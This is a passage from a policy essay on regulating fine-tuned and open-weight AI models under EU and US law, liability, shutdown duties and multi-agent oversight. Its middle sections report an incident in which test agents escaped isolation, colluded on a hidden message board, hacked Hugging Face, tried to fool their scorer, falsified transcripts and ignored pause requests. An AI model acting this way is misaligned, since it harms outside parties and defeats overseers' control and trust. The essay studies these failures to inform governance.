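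A custom model can fail any of these tests and pass the others. No inspector knows to look for the hospital pharmacy's private model. But if a wrong dose brings it to light, the hospital's managers answer for it, an inspector can have it tested, and the hospital can delete it. Anyone can find and test a model published under a pseudonym, but nobody answers for it, and deleting its page doesn't remove the copies people have downloaded. A model that a firm has fine-tuned on a closed provider's servers can pass all four tests if the provider cooperates. Many custom models inside licensed banks may therefore be easier to govern than a few anonymous ones.

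### When a downstream developer becomes a provider in the EU

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the company that trained the model and put it on the EU market. Providers must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and follow a copyright policy. Some must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

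A downstream developer becomes the provider of a model it has changed only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS. Because that is hard to measure, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines with a rule of thumb that a developer becomes a provider if modifying the model takes more than one third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same threshold and calls such cases exceptional.

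They are exceptional indeed. Take a base model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 7 trillion tokens. By the rule C ≈ 6PD, the training took

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations,

and one third of that is 9.8 × 10²³. A firm that fine-tunes all the weights on 100 million tokens uses 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/23,000 of the mark. The number of parameters is the same on both sides and cancels out, so the firm would have to train on 2.3 trillion tokens to become a provider. With LoRA it would need about 3.5 trillion, because training skips the step that works out updates for the frozen weights, roughly a third of the arithmetic.

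The base developer may not reveal how much computing it used. If the downstream developer can't be expected to know or estimate the amount, fixed thresholds apply instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. These are one third of 10²⁵ operations for a base model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for any other.

The fallback can give a very different result from the main rule. Thomson Reuters used about 2 × 10²² operations to continue the pre-training of Qwen3.5, and this stage accounted for less than half the cost of the company's final training run. If the later stages used the chips equally efficiently, the whole run took roughly 5 × 10²² operations, which is above the lower fallback of 3.3 × 10²². But if Alibaba trained the original model on 30 trillion tokens, the main rule would set the threshold at about 10²⁴,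 some twenty times what Thomson Reuters used. Whether a company in this position is a provider can therefore depend on whether it can estimate the original model's training compute, which only its supplier knows.

For most models, a new provider's duties cover only the data and computing it added, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the model carries systemic risk, however, the new provider must meet every duty for such models and notify the Commission.

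The larger weakness is that computing measures the work that went into a change, not its effect. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, points out that a small fine-tune of an open-weight model can materially alter its capabilities. Safeguards are even easier to alter, since a short training run on harmless instructions can weaken them. Because the one-third mark is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that such a small change significantly increased a model's systemic risk. In its FAQ, however, the Commission tells developers that they become providers "specifically when" they exceed the mark, so a developer who removed a model's refusals for $5 could reasonably argue that, under the Commission's own guidance, it had not become a provider.

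Base developers can't easily fill this gap. The provider of a model with systemic risk has to keep assessing the risk after release, but *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (Orrick, 2025) notes that the Act doesn't oblige downstream developers to tell the provider what they have changed. Orrick advises providers to include that duty and audit rights in the contract. This works when two companies negotiate a licence, but not for a model like Inkling, which anyone can download under a standard Apache licence without giving a name.

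### Duties that depend on the use

Small downstream developers still have duties under the AI Act, because it also regulates AI by what people use it for. Systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan count as high-risk, as do many that serve as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, test its accuracy and let people oversee it, however little computing power was used to build it. A bank that builds a credit-scoring model for its own use has the duties of both a provider and a deployer (an organisation that uses a system).

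A letting agency's screening model would be covered if it evaluates applicants' creditworthiness, but probably not if it only predicts which applicants will disturb their neighbours, although being rejected may affect an applicant in much the same way in both cases.

These rules do better on the four tests than the rules for general-purpose models. Many high-risk systems must go into an EU database, which helps authorities find them and identifies the provider responsible. Inspectors can assess the documentation, and national authorities can order a system off the market. But all of this depends on firms recognising that their use is high-risk and admitting it.

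In July 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus law postponed the high-risk AI rules to allow time for technical standards (Mayer Brown, 2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, a rejected borrower in the EU has to rely on older laws on discrimination and data protection. The duty to watermark AI-generated content begins sooner, on 2 December 2026, but a person who runs an image model at home can ignore it with little chance of being caught.

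### American thresholds

The leading American bill is aimed at the other end of the market. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and Congress has not passed it. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new frontier model it deploys, and report serious safety incidents.
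- A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI in the past 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly independent audit.
- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must hire a licensed outside body to keep assessing whether it has reduced catastrophic risk enough.

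The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations excludes many base models as well as nearly all custom ones. Training Inkling, for example, took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a ninth of the threshold. The same amount is just enough for EU law to presume systemic risk.

The bill's treatment of fine-tuning is ambiguous. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This sensibly stops a company from avoiding the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by training a model in stages. But suppose somebody publishes the weights of a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a student fine-tunes it for $5. On a literal reading, her model's total exceeds the threshold, so she is a frontier developer and must publish a risk report when she shares it. On another reading,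 she is a frontier developer only if she used that much computing herself. I think the second fits the bill's purpose better. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, says it is for a handful of companies and not for start-ups. A court would still have to interpret the wording, which is almost the same in California's existing law on frontier models, according to the legal database Counsel Stack.

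Another provision helps with open models because releasing a frontier model's weights, or letting customers fine-tune it in a new way, can count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new report. The developer would then have to publish its assessment no later than the release, after which an assessment can't change anything.

The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. Training methods keep improving, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2029 may well be more dangerous than one trained with 10²⁶ today. Congress would have to pass a new law before the department could cover the 2029 model.

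Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The July text bars states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. The new version would let any state law stand if it protects people more than the federal one, according to Trahan's summary of 19 November, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though she had not released the full text. A state could then presumably extend audits to smaller developers, which the July version would probably have prevented.

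So far, states have shown little interest in doing so. California's law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A Utah bill with the same two thresholds failed in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's rival draft of a federal bill would build on a framework limited to developers of very large models that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. These measures differ sharply on enforcement, but none is meant for a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model.

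Federal testing before release is voluntary. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up agency reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. It asks some companies to give the government 30 days with a model before releasing it, according to Mitchell, in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The order doesn't seem to mention open weights. An American company could presumably submit a model before publishing its weights, and the 30 days would be more useful than for a closed model, because the company can't withdraw the weights later. But the company may refuse, and a Chinese developer such as Moonshot has little reason to volunteer. The American and British institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 only after anyone could download it.

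### Whether small developers should be exempt

Cost alone is a strong reason to exempt small developers. Suppose an audit and its paperwork cost $200,000. That is 0.5% of what Thomson Reuters spent on its model, but forty times the cost of a $5,000 fine-tuning project. A small firm would abandon the project or keep quiet about it, so the requirement wouldn't make the model safer.

Regulators couldn't check every model either. Developers have been adding around 200 Qwen derivatives a day to Hugging Face, or about 73,000 a year. If 200 examiners each checked one model a day, 220 days a year, they could check 44,000. They would fall further behind every year even if they ignored derivatives of Llama and Gemma, and most of the models they checked would have hardly any users.

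But a developer's size doesn't limit the harm it can do. A person with no revenue can remove the safeguards from a powerful open model and publish the result, and every law described above would treat this more lightly than a new release by a laboratory with good safeguards, if it covered the act at all. I think legislators should close this gap by regulating the act regardless of the developer's size. They could require anyone who publishes a modified version of a frontier-scale model to state what they changed and whether they tested its refusals of harmful requests. An honest developer could do this in an afternoon. The rule wouldn't stop a malicious developer, but it would give hosting sites a clear reason to remove models published without the statement.

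Exempting someone from the duties on frontier developers also shouldn't exempt them from other duties. A lender with twelve employees can reject a creditworthy applicant as unfairly as a large bank can, and the applicant has the same interest in an explanation.

### Where rules could act

Legislators can regulate several points between the training of a base model and someone's harmful use of a custom one. What a rule covers depends on how the downstream developer made the custom model.

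| Where the rule acts | Ways of making a model that it reaches | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Base developers | All those that start from the base, through choices made before release | Changes made after the weights are public |
| Chips and clouds | Training from scratch and large continued pre-training | Fine-tuning on a few ordinary machines |
| Training services | Fine-tuning and distillation on the service's machines | Anything done after the customer downloads the weights |
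| Model hosts | Any, if the maker publishes the model | Private models and copies already downloaded |
| Deployers | Any, including prompts and retrieval alone | Private use by individuals |
| Harmful use | Any | Offenders whom nobody can identify |

Base developers are few, rich and easy to identify, so rules work best when applied to them before they release the weights. For example, the EU's duties on systemic risk should cover Inkling if its training exceeded 10²⁵ operations. Every downstream developer would then benefit from tests that only Thinking Machines had to pay for. However, European and American authorities have much less influence over a base developer in China that wants no business in their markets.

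Chip rules can reach foreign developers. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia has also begun to require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. These measures make it harder to train a new base model or continue pre-training on a large scale, but they have no practical effect on a person with one graphics card who downloads a finished base model.

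A training service sees more than a chipmaker does because it handles the customer's data and the resulting model. But it may not recognise a dangerous training job. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for example, accepted the insecure code that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Testing the finished model would work better than reading the data. A service such as Tinker could test how the model responds to a standard set of harmful requests before letting the customer download the weights, though the customer could then continue the training elsewhere.

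Rules on deployers cover all the methods, because a deployer is responsible for its decisions no matter who built the model. Colorado passed such a law in 2024 for AI that makes important decisions about people, then rewrote it in May 2026 while xAI and the US Justice Department were suing over it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the replacement relies on giving people notice, and a privacy group complained that it dropped many testing requirements. A rejected applicant can learn from a notice that a model was involved, but the notice doesn't help anyone judge whether the model works.

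Laws against harmful acts are the broadest. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Prosecutors don't have to show which model made an image or who trained the model, but they must find the person who published the image, and they act after the harm has begun.

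### Payment companies, liability and insurance

Private companies sometimes act before legislators do. Civitai, a site that hosted tens of thousands of AI models of real people, banned them in May 2025 after its card processor decided to drop it and possible replacements demanded changes. Pressure from the payment companies took only weeks to bring about a change that the site's own rules had not made in years. But in July the news site 404 Media found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face.

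This kind of pressure works on any host that needs to take payments, and it is hard to challenge. A legislature that bans a kind of model has to define it in public, and a court can review the ban, whereas a payment company can refuse business because it dislikes the publicity, and a maker of lawful models has no right of appeal. In the summer of 2025, payment companies' objections to adult content also led online game shops to remove games that were legal to sell. I would rather have legislators decide what hosts must remove and let payment companies follow, although in this case the payment companies acted faster, which helped the victims.

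Liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, can apply even when regulators don't know a model exists, because a court doesn't need to know about the model until it has hurt someone. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and didn't need to establish who had trained the model.

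It works less well against people who can't pay. If a model does damage H with probability p and its owner has assets A, the owner can expect to lose at most

p × min(H, A).

An owner with $100,000 whose model could do $10 million of damage bears 1% of the expected harm, so they have far too little reason to pay for testing. Compulsory insurance could correct this, because the premium would have to cover the expected claims and the insurer would want to see test results before setting it. But insurers don't yet have the years of claims data they need to set it accurately. Since January 2026, American insurers have also had standard clauses they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and many small firms may not notice the exclusion until they make a claim. Insurance also couldn't cover a pandemic, because no insurer could pay the claims.

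When a custom model fails, a court may also have to decide whether the base developer or the downstream developer is to blame. New EU rules, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and a firm that substantially modifies it as its manufacturer. They exempt free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. A patient harmed by a commercial medical model might therefore have a claim against the company that adapted it but not against a volunteer who published the base model for free. That seems fair when the adaptation caused the fault, but the company could also have to pay for faults in the base model that it could hardly have found.

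### Training across many places, and on one's own machine

Rules about computing power assume that large training runs happen in large data centres, which are easy to find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two ways this is changing. In distributed training, one company coordinates a run across several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. This is still easy to govern, because the company answers for the whole run. In decentralised training, many people contribute machines over the internet and nobody is in charge. No project has fully achieved this yet, but several start-ups are trying.

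Both rely on training copies of the model in parallel. Each of k sites starts from the same weights θ, trains on its own share of the data for a number of steps, and ends up with a change Δ_i. The sites then exchange their changes and average them:

θ_new = θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_k)/k.

Traditionally, the copies of the model synchronised at every training step, which required extremely fast connections. Newer methods let them train separately for much longer and cut the traffic by a factor of up to 500. INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters that contributors trained across continents, synchronised once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of changes is 20 gigabytes. Sending that in 38 minutes takes about 70 megabits a second, which many home internet connections can handle.

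A developer could use these methods to hide a training run by splitting it among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a modest amount of computing. This wouldn't change the developer's legal position, because the American thresholds count all the computing that went into a model, but it would make the breach harder to detect. Cloud companies could look for machines that regularly exchange large amounts of data, but they would have to share information about their customers to do it, and a developer can vary the timing of the exchanges to make the pattern harder to spot.

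For now, the amount of computing required protects better than detection does. Kryś and colleagues give the example of Folding@home, a volunteer protein-research project that pooled 280,000 GPUs at its peak and passed 10¹⁸ operations a second. They warn that AI training is a very different workload, so the comparison is rough. Even at perfect efficiency, a pool of that speed would need 116 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than three years to reach 10²⁶. Decentralised models had also performed worse than ordinary ones of similar size. Kryś and colleagues expect that the largest companies will keep their lead and that export controls on chips will stay relevant.

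Someone fine-tuning a model doesn't need any of these methods. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. At the rate Thomson Reuters' chips achieved, one chip would finish in under an hour, and a good gaming computer might take an evening. No threshold on computing power could distinguish this from playing a video game. The owner can then run the finished model offline, where only a search of the machine would reveal it.

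Someone with a copy of a large open-weight model usually can't serve it to thousands of people from home, because that takes expensive chips in a data centre. Authorities can act at the data centre against a fraud ring that needs to send a million messages, but not against a student who makes pictures of one classmate at home. If the model ran on a fully decentralised network, authorities would lose this control over large operations too, because nobody would own enough of the machines to shut it down.

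### Oversight inside firms

An authority that asks a bank for a list of its models will get only those the bank's managers know about. In *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, Bello and Hastings (2026) reviewed research on employees who use personal accounts with services such as ChatGPT for work. Of 24 studies of the risks, 14 examined data leaks and 10 examined managers' loss of visibility into employees' AI use. According to some of this work, employees turn to their own tools when the approved ones are slow or unsuitable, and banning those tools without offering a good alternative leads employees to hide their use.

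Bello and Hastings also built a mathematical model of what firms can do about it. They assume that about three quarters of the protection in standard AI rules is unenforceable when staff use personal accounts. If a firm has a share c of seven kinds of technical control, such as software that blocks confidential files from leaving the network, the unenforceable part falls to

0.75 × (1 − 0.9c).

With three of the seven controls it is 46%, and with all seven it is 7.5%. A ban alone leaves it at 75%. This last result is built into the model, because the formula gives a written policy no effect. Bello and Hastings say the model shows only the direction of effects and needs testing against real data.

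Most of these controls detect data on its way to an outside service, so they can miss custom models. An employee who fine-tunes a small model on a work laptop sends nothing outside, so the firm's secrets are safer but its managers are less likely to notice. If she uses the model to rank job applicants, the firm may be breaking the law without knowing it. A firm could reduce this risk by offering staff an approved place to train models, with built-in tests and a record of who made each model. Staff are more likely to register a model if doing so also gives them access to a faster computer.

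### What oversight costs

Any measure that lets regulators see more models also shows them more of what people do with those models. If training services had to read their customers' data, they would read patients' notes and confidential contracts. The clinic in the earlier example might then buy its own machine, leaving the authorities able to see less than before. Identity checks on people who rent large amounts of computing power reveal much less and affect far fewer people. Kryś and colleagues add that decentralised methods can protect privacy, because several hospitals could train a shared model without any of them handing over its records.

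Rules also make it harder for new companies to enter the market. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argued in December 2026 that conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also claims that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about productivity, and the figure doesn't measure what a small developer pays. Still, conflicting rules are a real burden for a ten-person firm that sells a hiring tool in thirty states.

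Mandatory audits would add a fixed cost to each new independent base model. A laboratory with $10 billion to spend could easily absorb it, but a public consortium like the Swiss one might not be able to. In such cases, governments could pay for the tests through publicly funded bodies such as AISI and CAISI, which already test open models.

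## Keeping many separately built systems under human control

An AI agent may act for hours without supervision. Its owner controls it if she can direct, correct and stop it. A society controls its AI systems if its courts, regulators and citizens can keep those systems, taken together, from doing serious harm, including harm that the owners want or don't mind.

A custom model can give its owner more control over an AI system while leaving society with less. Suppose a debt-collection firm rents a closed model to phone people who owe money. The model ends the call when someone says she is seriously ill, and the provider won't let customers change this. So the firm fine-tunes an open-weight model to keep talking. The new agent follows the firm's script exactly and stops when a manager tells it to, and no supplier can alter or withdraw it. But the provider's rule no longer restricts the firm,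 and a regulator will hear about the calls only if somebody complains. Better methods for making AI obedient would not help the people being called, because the agent already obeys the firm.

A custom model doesn't always strengthen its owner's control. Fine-tuning can cause misbehaviour the owner didn't intend, and the power to switch a system off is of little use to an owner who doesn't know what the system is doing, as was the case for one of the world's best-equipped AI developers in July 2026.

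### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several of the company's models could break into software. OpenAI ran them as agents in isolated environments, with reduced safeguards so that the tests would show their full ability, and meant to keep most of them off the internet and apart from one another. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. Many that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They got around the isolation, set up a shared message board and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that had never been solved.

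OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to evade, so the attack did not raise their scores.

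The first message between agents dates from 12 May. A team at OpenAI noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how important these findings were, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

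Lau and colleagues report that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day the investigation connected the company's agents to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some access credentials and found they had already been revoked.

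OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the research model that had led the attack and restricted researchers' access to it, as the company announced in July (OpenAI, 2026). It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

This is strong evidence that leaving AI to a few expert laboratories does not guarantee that it stays under control. OpenAI had skilled security staff, owned the machines and held the weights, yet its agents attacked another company for days before OpenAI knew. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also hacked three companies, during tests that were left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a partner. OpenAI had useful protections that it had not switched on for its own tests. It estimates that its current monitoring of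 agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, and that the software and instructions used with ChatGPT can make such attacks over 100 times less likely. Both are the company's own estimates, made in hindsight.

But the incident also shows an advantage of having few developers. Once it was traced to OpenAI, a single company could withdraw the model, open its records to outsiders and change how it trained the next one. OpenAI did so on its own terms, without an order from any authority. The outside researchers had six days on the premises, did not examine OpenAI's plans for fixing the problem, and had to let the company remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. If OpenAI had refused to stop, the government could probably have found a way to force it, as it had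 shown with Anthropic's Fable 5 a month earlier.

### The same attack with a thousand owners

Suppose instead that a thousand small firms had each been running one agent on a custom version of an open-weight model, and that 700 of these agents had joined the same attack.

Such an attack would have been less likely to start among small firms' agents. Open-weight models were still some months behind the frontier at cyber tasks. The agents behind the real attack also used an enormous amount of computing to reason about their tasks, which few small firms could afford, and most firms' agents would have been doing work like sorting invoices rather than trying to break into software. This protection is temporary, though, because OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon. Small firms' agents could also reach one another more easily in one respect, because many of them need internet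 access for their ordinary work and nobody tries to keep them apart.

Hugging Face would probably notice the attack just as quickly, since it detected the real one without OpenAI's help. Finding the owners would be harder. OpenAI could look for a pattern in the records of all its agents, whereas each small firm would see only its own agent behaving oddly, and might not be checking its records. Some owners might come forward, which would help Hugging Face understand the attack, but each could stop only its own agent. Even if every owner had a 99% chance of finding and stopping its agent, seven of the 700 would keep running on average, and the chance of stopping all of them would be below 0.1%. Seven agents would be much less dangerous than 700, unless they passed on what the others had learned.

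Investigators could work from a sample, as Wijk and colleagues did when they followed 30 randomly chosen agents to trace how the agents assigned work to one another. But OpenAI also gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts in one place. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that fully investigating a single incident could take weeks or months. With 700 owners, some records would be missing, others would contain customers' secrets, and some would be in countries whose authorities did not want to help.

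Withdrawing the model would be the hardest step. OpenAI had only one set of weights to lock away. The developer of an open-weight base could publish a corrected version, but every owner would have to download it, repeat the fine-tuning and test the result, and many wouldn't bother. If a thousand firms had been running their own models in July 2026, the incident would probably have been smaller but taken longer to end. Such an incident would get larger as open models improve, and no easier to end.

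### Failures between systems

Some failures arise only when several systems interact. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three kinds:

- Miscoordination: agents with compatible goals get in one another's way.
- Conflict: agents with different goals work against one another.
- Collusion: agents cooperate when people don't want them to.

All three occurred among OpenAI's agents, even though the same company had trained them all. Some blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. A few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Hundreds colluded to deceive the scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

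The agents also trusted one another too readily. One concluded it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused until another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in, although others refused and left.

Separately built agents might collude less. OpenAI believes its agents communicated without authorisation because it had trained them to work in teams. A debt collector's agent and a bank's agent would not have trained together, though they might share a base model that had learned the same habit. They would also have more cause for conflict, because their owners want different things.

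Conflict can also get worse as the number of owners grows. Suppose patients use agents to look for cancelled appointments on a hospital's booking site. One extra round of checks is worth g to an agent's owner, but it slows the site and costs all n owners a total of h. The owner bears only her share of that cost, so she gains from the extra checks whenever

g > h/n.

Suppose each extra check gains its owner £1 (g) and costs all the owners together £50 (h), split equally. With ten owners, each would bear £5 of the cost to gain £1, so none would have a reason to add checks. With a thousand, each would bear only 5p, so their agents would swamp the site with checks, even though every agent would be doing exactly what its owner wanted.

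Testing each agent alone wouldn't reveal this problem, and testing agents together quickly becomes impractical because five systems make 10 pairs, while a thousand make 499,500. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) therefore proposes governing the interactions between agents by having them exchange services in controlled markets, with rules for transactions, records that auditors can check, and reputations that follow each agent. The hospital could apply the simplest version by limiting each patient to one check a minute. This rule would work as well for custom models as for rented ones because the hospital wouldn't need to know which model anyone used.

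However, agents may deal with one another outside the market. OpenAI's agents built their own meeting place in an environment that experts had designed to keep them apart. The owner of a badly behaved agent can also escape its reputation by relaunching the same model under a new name. A market could prevent that by tying each agent to a verified person or company, though this would mean some loss of privacy.

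### AIs that check one another

Naam, who wants AI to be widely available, would like people "to use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". A bank could use one company's model to monitor another company's agent. With more makers, people would have more checkers to choose from and would depend less on any one company to find its own mistakes. For this to work, the checkers must be independent, capable enough, and have access to the agents' activity, and someone must act on their findings.

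Models built on the same base tend to make the same errors, so models with different brand names may not be independent checks on each other. The July incident suggests that an agent might also recruit its own checker. A message from a fellow agent was enough to overcome one agent's objections, and the output a checker reads could contain a similar message.

The checker may not need to be as capable as the agent, because recognising an attack is often easier than carrying one out. Several of OpenAI's agents called the attack unauthorised or unethical in their own reasoning, so a much weaker model could have raised the alarm. A weak checker would struggle more with an agent that concealed its actions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. When the agents explained why, they were trying to fool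 the automated scorer rather than people.

Access to an agent's records may be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's monitors can read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, but an outside checker may see only the results. A clinic, for example, couldn't send its agent's full records to another company without exposing patients' notes. Owners who can't share their data could instead download an open-weight model from a different maker and use it to check their agents on their own machines.

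A correct warning is useless if nobody responds to it. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, but the tests continued. The company now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A firm with twelve employees probably has nobody available overnight to do that. If its agent performs 100 tasks a day and the checker wrongly flags one in a thousand, the firm will get a false alarm about every ten days. It may never get a real one, and its staff could easily stop checking the alerts.

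The debt collector has no reason to act, because its agent is doing what it wants. Karpf (2026) makes a similar point about human monitors at AI companies in *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?*. He argues that bank regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. A checker could protect the people the debt collector phones only if it reported to somebody with comparable power over the firm.

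### Shutdown duties

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require the largest AI companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. American law doesn't currently require this, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would impose this duty on companies that offer others a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing and earn at least $500 million a year from it. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. An appeal would not suspend the order, and a company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

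With only a few closed developers, a shutdown order could take effect quickly, because a company that hosts its own model can stop it for everyone. But everyone who depends on the model then loses it at once, as Fable's users did. The bill would have the department consider moving such users to a backup system, and custom models could serve as backups. If hospitals had their own models, the government could shut down a dangerous system with less fear of the consequences.

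When AI systems have many owners, shutting them down is technically easy, because a firm can switch off its own machine. It is harder to get the order to every owner and check that they have all obeyed. The bill also exempts anyone who runs or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The department would update the other definitions every year, considering how developers make weights available and what compliance would cost small firms. It could therefore extend the duty to large businesses that host open models, but would have good reason to leave out a thousand small firms.

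The bill mainly addresses the owner's control. It describes a loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The debt collector's agent pursues the goal its operator intended, so under the bill it would count as under control even if it phoned many sick people.

Even the Hugging Face intrusion, which Lieu's office gives as a reason for the bill, might not count as an incident. The definition excludes structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A court could decide that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left the controlled environment. But the research model that led the attack was for internal use only, so the duty might not have covered it anyway.

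Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks shutdown duties might win the large majorities needed to override a presidential veto. He is less hopeful about stronger rules, because President Trump opposes binding AI regulation.

### Slowing down together

Shutdown duties apply to systems that have already been built. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should build more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Under his plan, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide.

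On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone used a new frontier model to improve later models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The Greek news site Infocom reports that authorities could also block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

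Voluntary coordination works best among few companies. If each company independently has a 95% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 77% with five companies and 8% with fifty. Evaluators can also work inside five companies much more easily than inside fifty, though even then they may not see everything. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

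Communication also gets harder as the number of developers grows. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed an earlier scheme: if a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses its work, and the others pause related work once they hear of it. Five laboratories could arrange this by telephone, but a warning to thousands of developers would in effect be public, and malicious owners could learn from it which capability to look for.

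Most downstream developers would not have to take part in a coordinated slowdown, because their models improve mainly when someone publishes a better base model. If all the base developers slowed down, downstream developers would too. Coordinated slowing therefore depends mostly on how many organisations can train a frontier base model.

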